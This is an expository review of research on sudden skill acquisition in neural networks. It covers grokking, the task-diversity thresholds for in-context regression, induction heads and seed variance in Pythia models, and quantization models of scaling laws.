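Grokking in the original sense requires a network to fit its training examples while it still fails on unseen ones. Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only about once, so their performance on training text and unseen text is unlikely to differ much. Kumar and colleagues note that grokking is impossible with unlimited data, because the training loss then tracks the loss on unseen examples. The parity experiments with fresh examples show that learning can still be sudden.

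Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for a similar delay in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed near its final value, even if the model hadn't yet trained on it. They then compared memorization with scores on mathematics, coding, common-sense and science benchmarks after light fine-tuning. They found no grokking across the model as a whole, but they reported "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of test questions rose well after the loss on similar training texts had levelled off.

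This evidence is weak because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so the grouping itself partly produces the sharp rise at that checkpoint. Their definition of memorization also includes good predictions on text outside the model's training data, which most researchers would call generalization.

They also proposed two progress measures that don't require test questions. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and the measures track how similar these routes are between texts and how smoothly they run from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy in all four areas, with coefficients of at least 0.92 in absolute value. But each correlation uses at most ten checkpoints, all taken after accuracy had begun to rise steadily. Almost any quantity that changes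 steadily during training would correlate with accuracy over that period, so the result doesn't show that the measures can predict an ability before it appears.

Small models trained for many passes don't always grok either. *Too Big to Think* reports that accuracy on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction problems levelled off near 98 percent, while accuracy on a held-out combination of numbers stayed at zero despite prolonged training. Varma and colleagues' explanation of a sharp transition requires a fast memorizing circuit, a slow general one and nothing in between, but they expect realistic models to have many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies.

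## In-context regression: how many different tasks a model must see

A network that groks learns one rule from its training set. Language models can also learn a rule from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given three English words with their Italian translations can translate a fourth. Several groups have studied how varied the training data must be before this works for rules the model has never seen. This is hard to study in text, so they use linear regression instead, where an experimenter can set the exact number of training tasks and calculate the best possible answer.

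### Two reference predictors

A task is a hidden list of D weights, w. Each input x is a list of D random numbers, and its output y is the sum of each number times its weight, plus some noise. The prompt contains input-output pairs that share the same w, followed by one more input whose output the model must predict.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on this problem with D = 8 and up to 16 pairs per prompt. Before training, they drew M weight lists at random, with M as high as 2^20 (about a million). They generated each training prompt from one of these lists, with new inputs and noise. Their standard run used 128 million prompts regardless of M, so changing M changed the diversity of the data but not the amount.

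They compared the transformer with two predictors. One, called dMMSE, is the best possible if the M training tasks are the only ones that exist. It takes a weighted average of the training lists, in which each list's weight is proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the prompt) / (2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other is ridge regression, which is the best possible if the weights can be anything drawn from a normal distribution. It makes no use of the training tasks and estimates w from the prompt alone. With a single input number per example, the estimate is

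w = (sum of x·y) / (sum of x² + σ²)

Suppose D = 1, σ² = 0.25, and the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3. A prompt from a new task with w = 2.2 contains ten examples with x = 1 and an average y of 2.2. Ridge regression estimates 22/10.25, or about 2.15. dMMSE gives w = 3 about nine million times as much weight as w = 1, so its estimate is almost exactly 3. More examples like these would move that estimate even closer to 3, although the true value is 2.2.

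### A threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched that of dMMSE, so it did as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, the transformer moved towards ridge regression. At 2^15 tasks it matched ridge even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where dMMSE still failed. The error, which is a continuous measure, changed smoothly over this range. Raventós and colleagues call this change a crossover.

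The effect of extra training reverses at a threshold number of tasks. At each M, Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of prompts per task by increasing the batch size. This made the transformer's predictions less like those of ridge regression between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks, and more like them from 2^15 tasks upwards. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same threshold. The crossover therefore gets steeper with more data, and they infer that it would become a true phase transition with infinitely many prompts per task. Three batch sizes are thin evidence for an infinite limit, but the reversal is well supported, and it means that below the threshold, more data from the same tasks makes a model worse at new ones.

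Above the threshold, the transformer does not minimize its training loss, since dMMSE would score better on the training tasks. To test whether the transformer had simply stored these tasks too imprecisely to tell them apart, the team blurred dMMSE by replacing each training task with a cloud of similar ones, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. How much accuracy a learner loses on its training tasks depends on its type. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), a kernel learner lost accuracy on the training tasks as their number grew, while a learner that adapts its features mainly improved on new tasks.

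The threshold rose from roughly 2^14 tasks at D = 8 to 2^15 at D = 16 and 2^16 at D = 32. This is slow compared with the exponential growth in the number of training tasks that dMMSE would need to cover the possibilities.

### The critical ratio in linear attention

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) solves a simpler version of the problem analytically. The network averages y·x over the pairs in the prompt, which gives a rough estimate of w, and multiplies the result by a learned matrix to make its prediction. Training then reduces to a regression with about d² parameters, where d is the number of weights per task.

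The theory lets d go to infinity while three ratios stay fixed:

- pairs per prompt divided by d, because estimating d weights takes on the order of d examples
- training tasks divided by d, because it takes on the order of d tasks to learn how tasks vary
- training prompts divided by d², because the matrix has about d² entries

The quantity of interest is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. If the prompts are very long, training data is plentiful and there is no noise, the formula reduces to

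gap = 1 − tasks/d if there are fewer than d tasks, and 0 otherwise

With d = 100, 60 random tasks span only 60 of the 100 directions that w can take. The matrix learns nothing useful about the other 40, so on average it misses 40 percent of the squared length of a new w. A hundred random tasks span all 100 directions. Noise makes the gap larger below the critical ratio but doesn't change that ratio.

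Even at this transition, the gap falls steadily to zero, and only its slope changes abruptly. The abrupt change in slope appears only when d and the ratios for prompt length and training data all go to infinity. When those ratios are finite, the gap shrinks smoothly, roughly as d divided by the number of tasks. Lu and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. The curves lined up when plotted against tasks/d, and the gap approached zero when tasks/d was somewhat below 1.

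Raventós and colleagues' threshold also grows in proportion to the dimension, but at 2,000 to 4,000 tasks per dimension instead of one. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) suggests this is likely because linear attention can't represent the memorizing predictor exactly. For linear attention, the critical ratio is the point where the tasks cover every direction. A full transformer can memorize the tasks, so its threshold is the point where training no longer leads it to do so, which takes many more tasks. Lu and colleagues also assume training to convergence on a fixed dataset, whereas language models see most of their text about once.

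### Larger models need more tasks

Raventós and colleagues found that a small transformer generalized from fewer tasks than their standard model. The small model, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width, had a threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, about an eighth of the standard model's. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, while making the standard model wider had no effect. With 2^13 training tasks, more data would thus push the small model towards the general method and the standard one towards memorizing. Someone who tested only the small model would overestimate how well the standard one generalizes. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

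Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied model size and the number of tasks together in up to 1,000 training runs. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. A model could therefore classify a digit from an unseen task only by using the labelled examples before it. A plain network given one image at a time could fit a number of tasks proportional to its size, as one would expect if it stores a fixed number of bits per parameter. Transformers solved unseen tasks only when the model was large and there were at least 8,192 (2^13) tasks.

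Kirsch and colleagues saw three kinds of behaviour as the number of training tasks grew. At first the model memorized its tasks and gained nothing from the examples in the prompt. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from. Eventually it learned from the examples on tasks outside its training set, including ones with pictures of clothing. They trained 32 runs with different seeds at each of several task counts around the last change. Nearly every run fell into one of two clusters, memorizing or generalizing, and some runs began to generalize at about 6,000 tasks. Averaging over seeds would hide this split and make the improvement look gradual.

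These findings are consistent with model size having two effects. A network needs some minimum capacity to carry out the general method, which is why Raventós and colleagues trained a larger transformer for D = 32. Beyond that minimum, extra parameters mostly let it memorize more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the ability to learn from examples tracked working memory, meaning how much information a network can carry forward while reading the prompt, and was only loosely related to parameter count.

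Their training runs also contained abrupt changes. In one, the loss stayed almost flat for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. More tasks made the plateau longer, so a run with too many tasks could reach the 50,000-step limit before the model had learned anything. When the team used the same label order in part of each batch, which gave the model something easy to memorize first, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

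### Bursty and long-tailed data

Unlike the data in these experiments, natural text has topics that come in clusters and vary enormously in frequency. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested both properties with images of characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or copy them from the context. The test used new characters with arbitrary labels, which a model could get right only by copying.

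In-context learning improved as more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning the character in question appeared several times in the context. It also improved as the number of character classes rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, while recall of memorized labels got worse. When all classes were equally common, no model did well at both in-context learning and recall.

Models could both memorize classes and use context when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which a class's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^a. The best exponent was a = 1, close to that of natural languages. With 12,800 classes and this exponent, the ten most common classes account for about 29 percent of the data, and the class ranked 10,000th for about 0.001 percent. The models memorized only the common classes and had to rely on context for the rare ones. Recurrent networks of the same size, tested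 on bursty data with 1,600 classes, never learned to use context under any of the training settings tried.

### Why in-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues also noticed that some models used the context early in training and later drifted towards memorized labels. Raventós and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small transformer when the number of tasks was below the threshold. Its predictions approached ridge regression and then moved away, and each doubling of the number of tasks delayed the closest approach by about 39 percent. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the split in a simplified model, where the error on test prompts rises during training if there are few tasks and falls throughout if there are many.

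Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain fading as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat a transformer's output as a mixture of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor, with

log odds of memorizing = γ · N^(1−α) · (loss advantage) − (complexity cost)

N is the number of training steps, the loss advantage is how much better memorizing does than generalizing on the training tasks, and the complexity cost reflects how much longer a description memorizing needs. Early in training the cost outweighs the advantage, so the model generalizes. As N grows, the loss advantage accumulates and can eventually outweigh the cost. More tasks raise the cost and shrink the advantage. Because α is positive, halving the advantage more than doubles the time until the model switches to memorizing. The theory therefore predicts that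 this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, which matches the experimental results.

With three constants fitted per setting, the formula closely matched transformers' predictions on regression, classification and a simpler counting task. It also implies a rapid but continuous change at the boundary. Widening the network's feedforward layers lowered the fitted penalty for complexity, which is consistent with the finding that larger models memorize more. But Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing code and data, and they acknowledge that this may be a poor guide to what is complex for a transformer.

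Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about very long training. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled their small transformer's training time and found the same threshold, and models trained on more tasks than that still approached ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, which would make the threshold depend partly on when training stops.

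Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a partial reconciliation based on two thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Each chain is a table of how likely each of ten symbols is to follow the current one. A network could generalize by using an induction head to check what followed the current symbol earlier in the prompt, or it could identify the chain and recall its table.

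| Number of chains | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes, and never learns the general method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalizes first, then memorizes if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalizes, and by extrapolation never memorizes |

The lower threshold depends on whether memorization or the general method forms first. Memorizing takes longer as the number of chains grows, while the general method takes about the same time to form. At 94 chains, each of 64 runs that differed only in seed either generalized early or never did. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the general method, the threshold roughly doubled, and when they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold. Neither change reduced the network's capacity.

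The upper threshold does appear to depend on capacity, particularly in the layer that turns an identified chain into predictions. In a simplified version, removing one hidden layer there cut the threshold by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 chains is extrapolated from how fast the time to memorize grows, because no run can show that a model will never memorize. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains memorized, gave about 5,000. Just below the threshold, memorizing takes a very long time. Under the fitted power law, going from 3,500 to 6,300 chains multiplies that time by about 25, so in any real run it is hard to tell whether a model is slowly drifting towards memorizing or will keep its general solution permanently.

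### Counting the tasks in web text

Raventós and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks. Translating medical leaflets and translating contracts, for example, could be one task or two. Their regression tasks were independent random draws, so counting them measured their diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces instead of a simple count. The linear theory also suggests that counting can mislead, because a near-copy of an existing task raises the count but adds almost no new direction.

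How often each task appears also complicates the count. Every task in the regression experiments was equally common, but if tasks on the web follow something like Zipf's law, a model may memorize the common ones while the rare ones lead it to learn general methods, so there may be no single threshold for the whole corpus.

Cagnetta and Christensen come closest to a measure for text. In their model, each document has one of a fixed number of topics, and a topic is just a list of word frequencies. The general method estimates the next word from the counts in the document so far:

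probability of a word = (its count + 1) / (words so far + vocabulary size)

The amount of data needed to learn the general method doesn't depend on the number of topics. Memorizing the topics is slower. The excess loss from memorizing is about topics × vocabulary / (2 × training tokens), so with 512 topics and 32 words, it takes around 164,000 tokens to bring the excess down to 0.05. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the general method first and uses it for longer before memorizing replaces it. One-layer transformers matched these predictions, which used no fitted constants.

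For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives an excess of 0.05 for 15 million topics after 15 trillion training tokens. But a model with 8 billion parameters, which can store about 29 billion bits, could hold the frequencies of only about 290,000 topics, even at one bit per number. On these assumptions, it would run out of memory long before it ran out of data and have to keep using the general method for most topics. The estimate of 290,000 could be wrong by orders of magnitude, because real topics share most of their word frequencies, which reduces the bits needed for each topic, but also differ in word order, which takes more bits to store.

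Developers could look for the threshold without counting tasks by training longer on the same mixture and checking whether performance on new tasks rises or falls. The test tasks must be absent from the training data, which is easy to ensure in regression but very hard with text from the web.

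## Pythia language models: sudden skills under a smooth loss curve

Researchers can't count the tasks in web text, but they can record when a model trained on it learns a particular skill. Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, suits this work because checkpoints from throughout training are public. The models' average loss falls smoothly, but the probability they assign to the right answer on a single example can jump from one checkpoint to the next. Models that differ only in their random seed can learn the same skill at very different times, and some small models never learn it.

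### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language-model training is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that looks back from each token to earlier ones and copies information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated sequence. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they produce "sat" in three steps:

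1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it. The token "sat" now carries the information that it follows "cat".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token that follows an earlier copy of the current token, "cat". It finds "sat".
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

The same steps work for random tokens the model has never seen together, so the model is applying a general rule rather than repeating a memorized phrase.

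Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the models had seen 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Perplexity at the 500th token thus went from less than 14 percent lower than at the 50th to about 33 percent lower. The final difference was about the same for models of many sizes. Only one-layer models did not show this increase, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer.

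The change left a small bump in the training curve, the only place where the loss began to fall faster instead of more slowly. The bump was visible because repetition is so common in text. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it recurred. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

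To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues modified the network so that a single head could also match on the previous token. One-layer models now showed the improvement too, and larger ones showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and for some of them the team had just 15 checkpoints.

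*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar jump in a small network trained to label an item using labelled examples in the prompt. The network first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the prompt, ignoring the other three possible labels. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

### Ten runs at each size

*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested individual skills in models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and found much larger differences between seeds.

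In one test, the model had to copy a sequence of numbers. The prompt contained the full sequence and then repeated it without its last token, which the model had to supply. The team counted the skill as learned from the first checkpoint at which the right token was the model's most likely prediction. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it. Some runs of the smaller models also learned it, but others still failed at the end of training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the times varied widely between runs of the same size.

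If one run of a small model learns to copy the string, that many parameters are evidently enough, so a lack of capacity alone can't explain why another run of the same size fails. The team attributes the differences between runs to the initial weights, although the seeds in *PolyPythias* also changed the order of the training data.

The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints. Since probability is a continuous measure, the jump isn't an artefact of scoring. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so the rise could have been gradual between them. Each test also used a single example, and the same run learned to copy different strings at different times. Average accuracy over many strings would therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one string.

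Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the network. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that solved it and recorded each head's attention pattern, meaning how much each token drew on every earlier one. They then ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, which had failed, and forced one head at a time to use its later pattern. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects restored most of the missing ability. The earlier checkpoint could already do much of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

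For copying, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that should come next, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues described. Replacing patterns also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and naming Mary rather than John as the recipient in a sentence about both. The last skill was often missing from runs even at about 124 million parameters.

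The team chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example it used to measure the recovery, which may exaggerate the result. The overlap in important heads between strings reduces this concern somewhat. In seven runs of the largest model, about six of the top 16 heads for one string were also in the top 16 for another, compared with one or two expected by chance.

### Why some attention patterns take so long to find

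Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model reads 16 random input bits and predicts 16 more, each the parity of three specific input bits. Every training example contains all 16 parity problems, so they are equally common. A one-layer transformer still learned them at different times, with a sudden drop in loss for each. The order changed with the random seed.

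The difficulty depended on the number of input bits and the share of them that mattered. With 8 input bits, the model could learn every version of the task. With 16, it struggled most when each answer depended on about half of them. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each answer depended on one bit or all of them. The number of possible patterns roughly explains this. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32, but only one way to choose all 32.

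In another task, the model predicted successive rows of cells, where each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row above. Although the pattern is simple, the model took longer to start improving as the rows got longer, and at 512 cells it made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right three cells, the initial plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every length. The slow part was therefore learning which cells to attend to, and the remaining computation was comparatively easy.

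Larger language models may learn such skills sooner because they usually have more attention heads. Adding heads lowered the final loss on both artificial tasks, and the team suspects that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern. If that chance were 1 percent in a given stretch of training, the chance that at least one head would learn the pattern would be about 8 percent with 8 heads and 47 percent with 64.

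Parameter count alone doesn't determine success. On the parity task, adding layers made training worse, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed completely. A model with 128 very small heads learned parity quickly but was slow on the task with rows of cells, where each head had to store more information. The explanation is still a hypothesis for Pythia, because the team didn't vary the number of heads independently in language models. The team also tested only elementary skills, in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters.

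### One run, the median and the mean

If success depends partly on luck, the shape of a scaling curve depends on how many models are trained at each size and how their scores are summarized. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores had two peaks, one for runs that failed and one for runs that did well. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

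Suppose, for example, that a successful run scores 80 percent, a failed run scores zero, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

| Model size | Chance of success | One run per size (example) | Median of many runs | Mean of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 45% | 80 | 0 | 36 |
| 4 | 55% | 80 | 80 | 44 |
| 5 | 70% | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| 6 | 90% | 80 | 80 | 72 |

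The mean rises smoothly, while the median jumps between sizes 3 and 4, where the chance of success passes one half. A laboratory that trained one model per size would see a single clean jump about 40 percent of the time, and the size at which it appeared would depend on luck. In most other cases the scores would go up and down. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size, so their results can't show whether a jump reflects a critical size or a lucky run.

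There was also a real threshold, with highly successful runs appearing suddenly once the models had three layers, or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so an experimenter who did one run per size would probably overestimate the capacity required.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The two groups also explain some cases in which performance gets worse before it gets better. On a counting task, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. It fell at first because runs became less likely to succeed, even though the accuracy of successful runs improved throughout.

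To study larger models with less compute, the team took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with up to 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the new training data, the smaller model's runs split into one group with accuracy near zero and another at 25 percent or above. All the larger model's runs scored around 25 percent or higher. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the two groups differed mostly in whether they answered with a valid option. With 5 percent MMLU data, most of the smaller model's runs failed to learn this format, and with more than 20 percent, all of them learned it. Increasing the share of MMLU data therefore had much the same effect as using a larger model.

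Over the same 80 runs, the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single, nearly symmetrical peak. The average loss can therefore be stable across seeds while a particular ability isn't, which is compatible with the general stability that *PolyPythias* found. But resetting only the last layers is a limited substitute for training from scratch, since all the runs inherit the same earlier layers.

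A larger model can also apply the wrong rule more consistently. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb. They then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. In one setting, three-layer models mostly scored about 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the simpler rule.

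### How sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the idea that a smooth loss can be the sum of many sudden gains into a derivation of scaling laws. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given unit or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used units first, and the frequencies follow a power law:

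frequency of skill k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on one skill, and that lacking the skill always costs the same amount of extra loss. After a network has learned the n most common skills, its excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of those it still lacks:

(n+1)^−(α+1) + (n+2)^−(α+1) + (n+3)^−(α+1) + ...

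For large n, this sum is close to the integral of x^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α, so the excess loss falls in proportion to n^−α. The numbers for α = 0.4 are as follows.

| Skills learned (n) | Frequency of skill n | Time to learn skill n, relative to the first | Excess loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1 | 68% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 631 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 15,849 | 5% |

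The hundredth skill removes only 0.05 percent of the original excess loss. Each tenfold increase in the number of skills removes about 60 percent of the remaining excess loss.

The scaling law depends on what limits the number of skills, n. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, as in the time column of the table, the network has roughly S^(1/(α+1)) skills after S training steps, and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). The same exponent applies to the amount of data if each skill requires a fixed number of examples.

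In the Chinchilla scaling law, the exponent for parameters is 0.34, so the theory predicts an exponent for data of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. The fitted value was 0.28, which is reasonably close, although other theories also predict power laws.

### Many parity tasks with an exact solution

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. It combines 500 sparse parity tasks, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100, and control bits that indicate which task to solve. With α = 0.4, the most common task makes up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about 0.006 percent.

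They trained networks with one hidden layer on this mixture. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. The mean loss followed power laws in parameters, data and training steps. This shows that sudden gains on individual tasks can add up to smooth scaling, at least when the data has the right structure. The curves against parameter count were noisier than those against data, possibly because the initial weights affected which tasks each network learned.

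Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, found an exact solution for a simplified version. Their model already contains the right function for every task and only has to adjust how strongly it uses each one. This strength is the product of two weights, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. As a fraction of its final value, the strength at time t is

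R(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R(0) − 1) · e^(−c·p·t))

where p is the skill's frequency, R(0) its initial strength and c a constant that includes the learning rate. If time is measured in units of 1/(c·p), the rise from 5 to 95 percent always takes 5.9 units. The wait before it depends on the starting value. A skill that starts at one ten-thousandth of full strength reaches 5 percent after 6.3 units, while one that starts at one hundred-millionth takes 15.5. Each skill therefore follows a continuous S-curve, which looks more abrupt the weaker the skill is at the start.

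The solution also predicts that a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a real two-layer network trained on a single parity task, then predicted how a network would learn five tasks with α = 0.6. The second task should take 3 times as long as the first, and the fifth 13 times as long. The predictions matched when each skill began to appear, but the real network took longer than predicted to perfect each skill because its hidden units contributed at different speeds. In a transformer, the times at which skills began to appear followed the same power law.

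They made similar predictions for data and network size. A skill required about 800 of its own examples, which in the five-task mixture means about 1,350 examples in total for the most common task and 17,700 for the rarest. Each skill required about four hidden units, but the results varied more between runs because a network sometimes used its units for a rare task before it had learned a common one.

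This forecast of skills that hadn't yet appeared was successful, but the conditions were favourable. Nam and colleagues knew the frequency of every task, and all the tasks were equally difficult. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a language model's abilities in the same way by estimating how often each skill helps to predict the training text. That would require a list of skills and a way to measure the difficulty of each.

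### Frequency, competition and difficulty

Frequency doesn't fully determine when a network learns a skill, even in simple cases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a two-layer network on two parity tasks, one of them ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times expected from its frequency. The network began to make rapid progress on the rare task just after it had learned the common one. The researchers call this the domino effect.

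Their explanation depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Plain gradient descent adds the gradients of the two skills, so independent skills don't interfere and the rarer one takes proportionally longer to learn. Other optimizers respond less to the size of a gradient. At the extreme, sign descent uses only the gradient's sign and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount.

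Suppose that for one parameter the common skill's gradient is +0.9 and the rare skill's is −0.1. The total is +0.8, so the step helps only the common skill. Once the network has nearly learned that skill and its gradient has shrunk to +0.01, the total is −0.09, and the rare skill gets a full-size step. In simulations with sign descent, the rare skill took about twice as long as the common one no matter how rare it was. Adam, the optimizer in the parity experiment, behaves somewhere between sign descent and plain gradient descent.

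Competition of this kind would change the scaling law. If skills were learned one at a time and each took equally long, learning n skills would take time proportional to n instead of n^(α+1). With α = 0.4, ten times as much training would leave 40 percent of the excess loss instead of 52 percent. But Liu and colleagues saw a strict sequence only when the skill frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills. Skills can also be learned in sequence because later ones build on earlier ones, a dependence the quantization model does not include.

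The order in which a network learns skills also depends on their difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues trained a network on 16 equally common parity problems at once, but it learned them at different times. Their experiments with longer inputs show that a simple rule can take much longer to learn if the relevant tokens are hard to locate. Frequency is therefore a useful first guess about the order, but a common skill with a difficult attention pattern could appear long after a rare, easy one.

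The Pythia results also suggest that parameters do more than store skills. Larger Pythia models acquired the same skills earlier and more reliably than smaller ones, including skills that some of the smaller models had room for. In the quantization model, a larger network learns more skills only because it has room for them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks also learn more efficiently, which their model leaves out.

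### Are skills separate in real text?

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding tables. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They explain this with terms borrowed from genetics. Predicting a "monogenic" token depends on a single skill, as some inherited diseases depend on a single gene, while predicting a "polygenic" token depends on many skills.

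The explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, since a sum of enough small jumps can fit any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler account. They also warn that some apparent jumps could be noise, because they had only one seed per model size. The later experiments with ten seeds partly answer this objection, since sudden changes appeared within individual runs, though their timing was partly random.

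The team looked for the skills themselves by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouping those whose losses had similar gradients. If two predictions use the same part of the network, training on either should change similar parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

Group sizes fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24. The scaling law for the Pythia models predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This agreement is weak evidence because the prediction depends on how one fits the loss. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would give −1.34 instead. The sample also included only tokens that a small model already predicted well, so it provides little evidence about the rarer skills that larger models acquire.

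Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method that allows one token to depend on several skills. It splits each change in a token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. The contribution of one direction is approximately

(slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction)

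plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the slope is −2 in one direction and +1 in another, and the parameters move by 0.1 and 0.2. The contributions are −0.2 and +0.2, so the token's loss stays the same although two things have changed. The method then groups tokens whose contributions in a given direction change at similar times.

The researchers first tried the new method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they could identify the position of each digit but not whether the sum required a carry. Even in the best group, only 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. With the new method, the best group reached 97 percent, and 36 percent of all groups changed suddenly after the average loss had levelled off. Grouping by ordinary loss found no such late changes.

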